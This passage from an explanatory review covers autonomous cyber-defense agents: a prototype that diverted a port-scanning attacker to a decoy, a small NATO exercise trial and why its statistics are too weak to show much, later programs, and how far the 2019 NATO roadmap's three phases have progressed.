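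The demonstration network had an attacking computer, a web server, a decoy and an intrusion detection program called Suricata. An operator used the attacking computer to run a port scan of the web server, probing it to find out what services it offered. Suricata detected the scan and wrote an alert to a file that the agent was watching. The agent looked up the permitted response, checked it against a rule that protected its own management network, and sent the web server a command. For the next five minutes, the server redirected all traffic from the attacking computer to the decoy. When the operator tried to open the website from that computer again, a page from a fake storage device appeared.

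The table compares the prototype with the functions in the architecture.

| Function | What AICAproto21 had |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Read Suricata's alerts |
| World state identification | Accepted each alert as true |
| Planning | Looked up a response in a fixed list with one entry |
| Action selection | Took the first response that the rules allowed |
| Action execution | Sent one command to the web server |
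| Collaboration | Exchanged data with other programs, but not with other agents |
| Learning | An empty placeholder |
| Stealth and self-preservation | None described |

AICAproto21 showed that the parts of such an agent could pass information to each other and produce a response. Every Suricata alert led to the same action, so the prototype didn't show that the agent could judge an attack. A false alarm about a friendly computer would have diverted that computer's traffic for five minutes.

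Blakely and colleagues struggled to find a general way to connect the framework to different outside systems. They also doubted that a drone or weapon with a small processor could run so many containers at once. They left open whether the savings from rewriting the agent as a single compact program would justify the work. The prototype had run only on ordinary Linux computers, so a builder would still have to test it on a vehicle.

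### The trial at Cyber Coalition 2022

Argonne National Laboratory tested an AICA prototype with human teams in November 2022 at Cyber Coalition, NATO's main cyber defense exercise, in Estonia. Argonne researchers had earlier helped build AICAproto21. Six teams working remotely from different countries had to set up computer systems and a simulated micro-grid, a small local electricity network, for an imaginary military base. They then had to keep everything running while attacking one another. If a team's power was out for more than ten minutes, its critical systems could fail. None of the teams knew the scenario or the networks in advance.

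In *Evaluation of an autonomous intelligent cyberdefense agent at NATO cyber coalition exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) report that a randomly chosen half of the teams received the agent. It gathered data, mapped how attack patterns, network traffic and target systems were related, and advised its team on what to do next. The researchers measured how long each team's systems stayed up and asked the teams for their assessments.

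All six teams kept their grids online, so that result is not evidence that the agent helped. Benjamin Blakely, who led the experiment, found it valuable to see how the agent represented the network. The trial also showed that the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work. It mostly tested the agent as an assistant, since people were available throughout and the agent never had to defend a platform alone.

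Random assignment was a good choice because it kept the researchers from giving the agent to the strongest teams. But six teams are too few to show much. Even if all three teams with the agent had stayed up longer than all three without it, the result would have failed the usual statistical test. There are 20 ways to choose three teams from six, so chance alone would produce that result one time in 20, and the opposite result just as often. The combined chance is one in ten, and the usual test allows only one in 20.

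The success of the three teams with the agent is equally weak evidence of reliability. Three successes in three attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. Researchers would need about 60 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 90%.

The teams also affected each other's results. If the agent freed some of its team's members to attack more, the other teams' systems might have gone down more often, making the agent look better at defense than it was. The teams also knew whether they had the agent, which could have influenced their own assessments.

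A better design for six teams would have each one play twice, once with the agent and once without, in random order and against an outside attacker. If the agent made no difference, all six teams would do better with it, or all six would do worse, only one time in 32 by chance. Each team would need a different scenario the second time so that it couldn't repeat what it had learned in the first.

Exercises can still reveal things that automated tests can't, such as whether operators understand the agent's advice. But Ligo and colleagues warn that attack exercises are expensive, usually happen only once, and depend heavily on the skill of the attacking team. They also tend to focus on whether an attacker gets in and whether anyone notices, and give little information about recovery. A sensible program would use automated runs to estimate how often the agent fails, and use exercises to study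 how people respond when it does.

### Later work on real and emulated systems

Published trials since 2022 have mostly involved connected networks or test equipment. Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence program had moved agents from a simulator to a system with some physical hardware, and was due to end in March 2025 after four years. Its newsletter, ARCD (2025), mentions demonstration days in September 2024. Demonstrations are weaker evidence than controlled trials because the developers usually choose the conditions.

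Argonne National Laboratory has extended its NATO work into an agent called Descartes, which learns what is normal on a network and is meant to balance cyber defense against the needs of the mission. The laboratory says Descartes has potential in settings that include power grids and military vehicles, but this doesn't show that it works there. *IRSDA* (2025) proposes agents that respond to intrusions in different parts of a company network using a central knowledge base. This design would suit a headquarters better than a jammed drone, which couldn't reach the knowledge base. Project Griffin may eventually provide evidence from the US Army's own networks, but those also normally have working links.

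Small platforms have received less attention, although Kott's 2018 paper, *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, already mentions an autonomous agent on a quadcopter drone. Installing an agent on a drone shows that the software fits. A convincing trial would also have to cut the drone's communications link, release malware that resists the agent, and compare the drone's flight with and without the agent.

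### The 2019 roadmap

The NATO group's roadmap had three phases, each ending in a test. If work had begun when Kott and colleagues published the roadmap in September 2019 and had kept to their estimates, the phases would have ended in late 2021, late 2024, and late 2027 or 2028.

| Phase | Closing test | Closest result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Planning and acting (2 years) | The agent's plans for repairing a compromised system compare well with those of experienced human defenders | The comparison of AI and human plans at Locked Shields 2025 | The plans covered what to defend and how to allocate resources, not how to repair a system |
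| 2: Learning (3 years) | After the malware changes its behavior significantly, the agent restores acceptable performance within a few attempts at learning | Simulated defenders that coped with new attacker abilities after retraining | The retraining took place in a simulator, against attackers that had already learned the new abilities |
| 3: Cooperation, stealth and trust (3 to 4 years) | Several agents resolve a compromise that none of them could handle alone | Teams of five agents that contained attacks in CAGE 4 | The network was simulated, and the agents didn't have to hide from malware |

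No published result shows a system passing any of the three tests in full. AICAproto21 appeared about when the first phase should have ended, but it had no planner, so there were no plans to compare with a human's.

The first test may now be the easiest to pass. Current AI models can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks, and planning a repair requires much of the same knowledge. But the first phase also requires the agent to run on a small computing device, so a large model in a data center wouldn't complete it, even with excellent plans.

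The designers describe the first test as "Turing-like", after the test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. But a plan that looks human isn't necessarily good. A stronger test would carry out both sets of plans on copies of the same damaged vehicle and compare how much of the mission each set saved. The other tests also need firmer definitions. "Acceptable performance" could mean 60% of normal or 95%, and testers should choose the figure before they see the results. In the third test, they would also have to run each agent alone against the same attack to show that it needed help.

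The group's other estimate, from Théron and Kott, was that everyday military use was at least 10 to 15 years away. This is compatible with the roadmap's eight or nine years because the roadmap ends with a prototype. If the roadmap had gone to plan, one to seven years would have remained to turn the prototype into something armed forces could buy and use.

Much of that time would go to certification. In another chapter of Kott's book, Shouhuai Xu calls for extensive tests on real networks, with attackers as skilled at planning and writing malware as real ones. These tests would also check whether the agent interferes with other software on the same computer, or vice versa. Kott and colleagues ask whether the usual verification methods can be applied to an agent's knowledge at all, a harder question that they hadn't answered.
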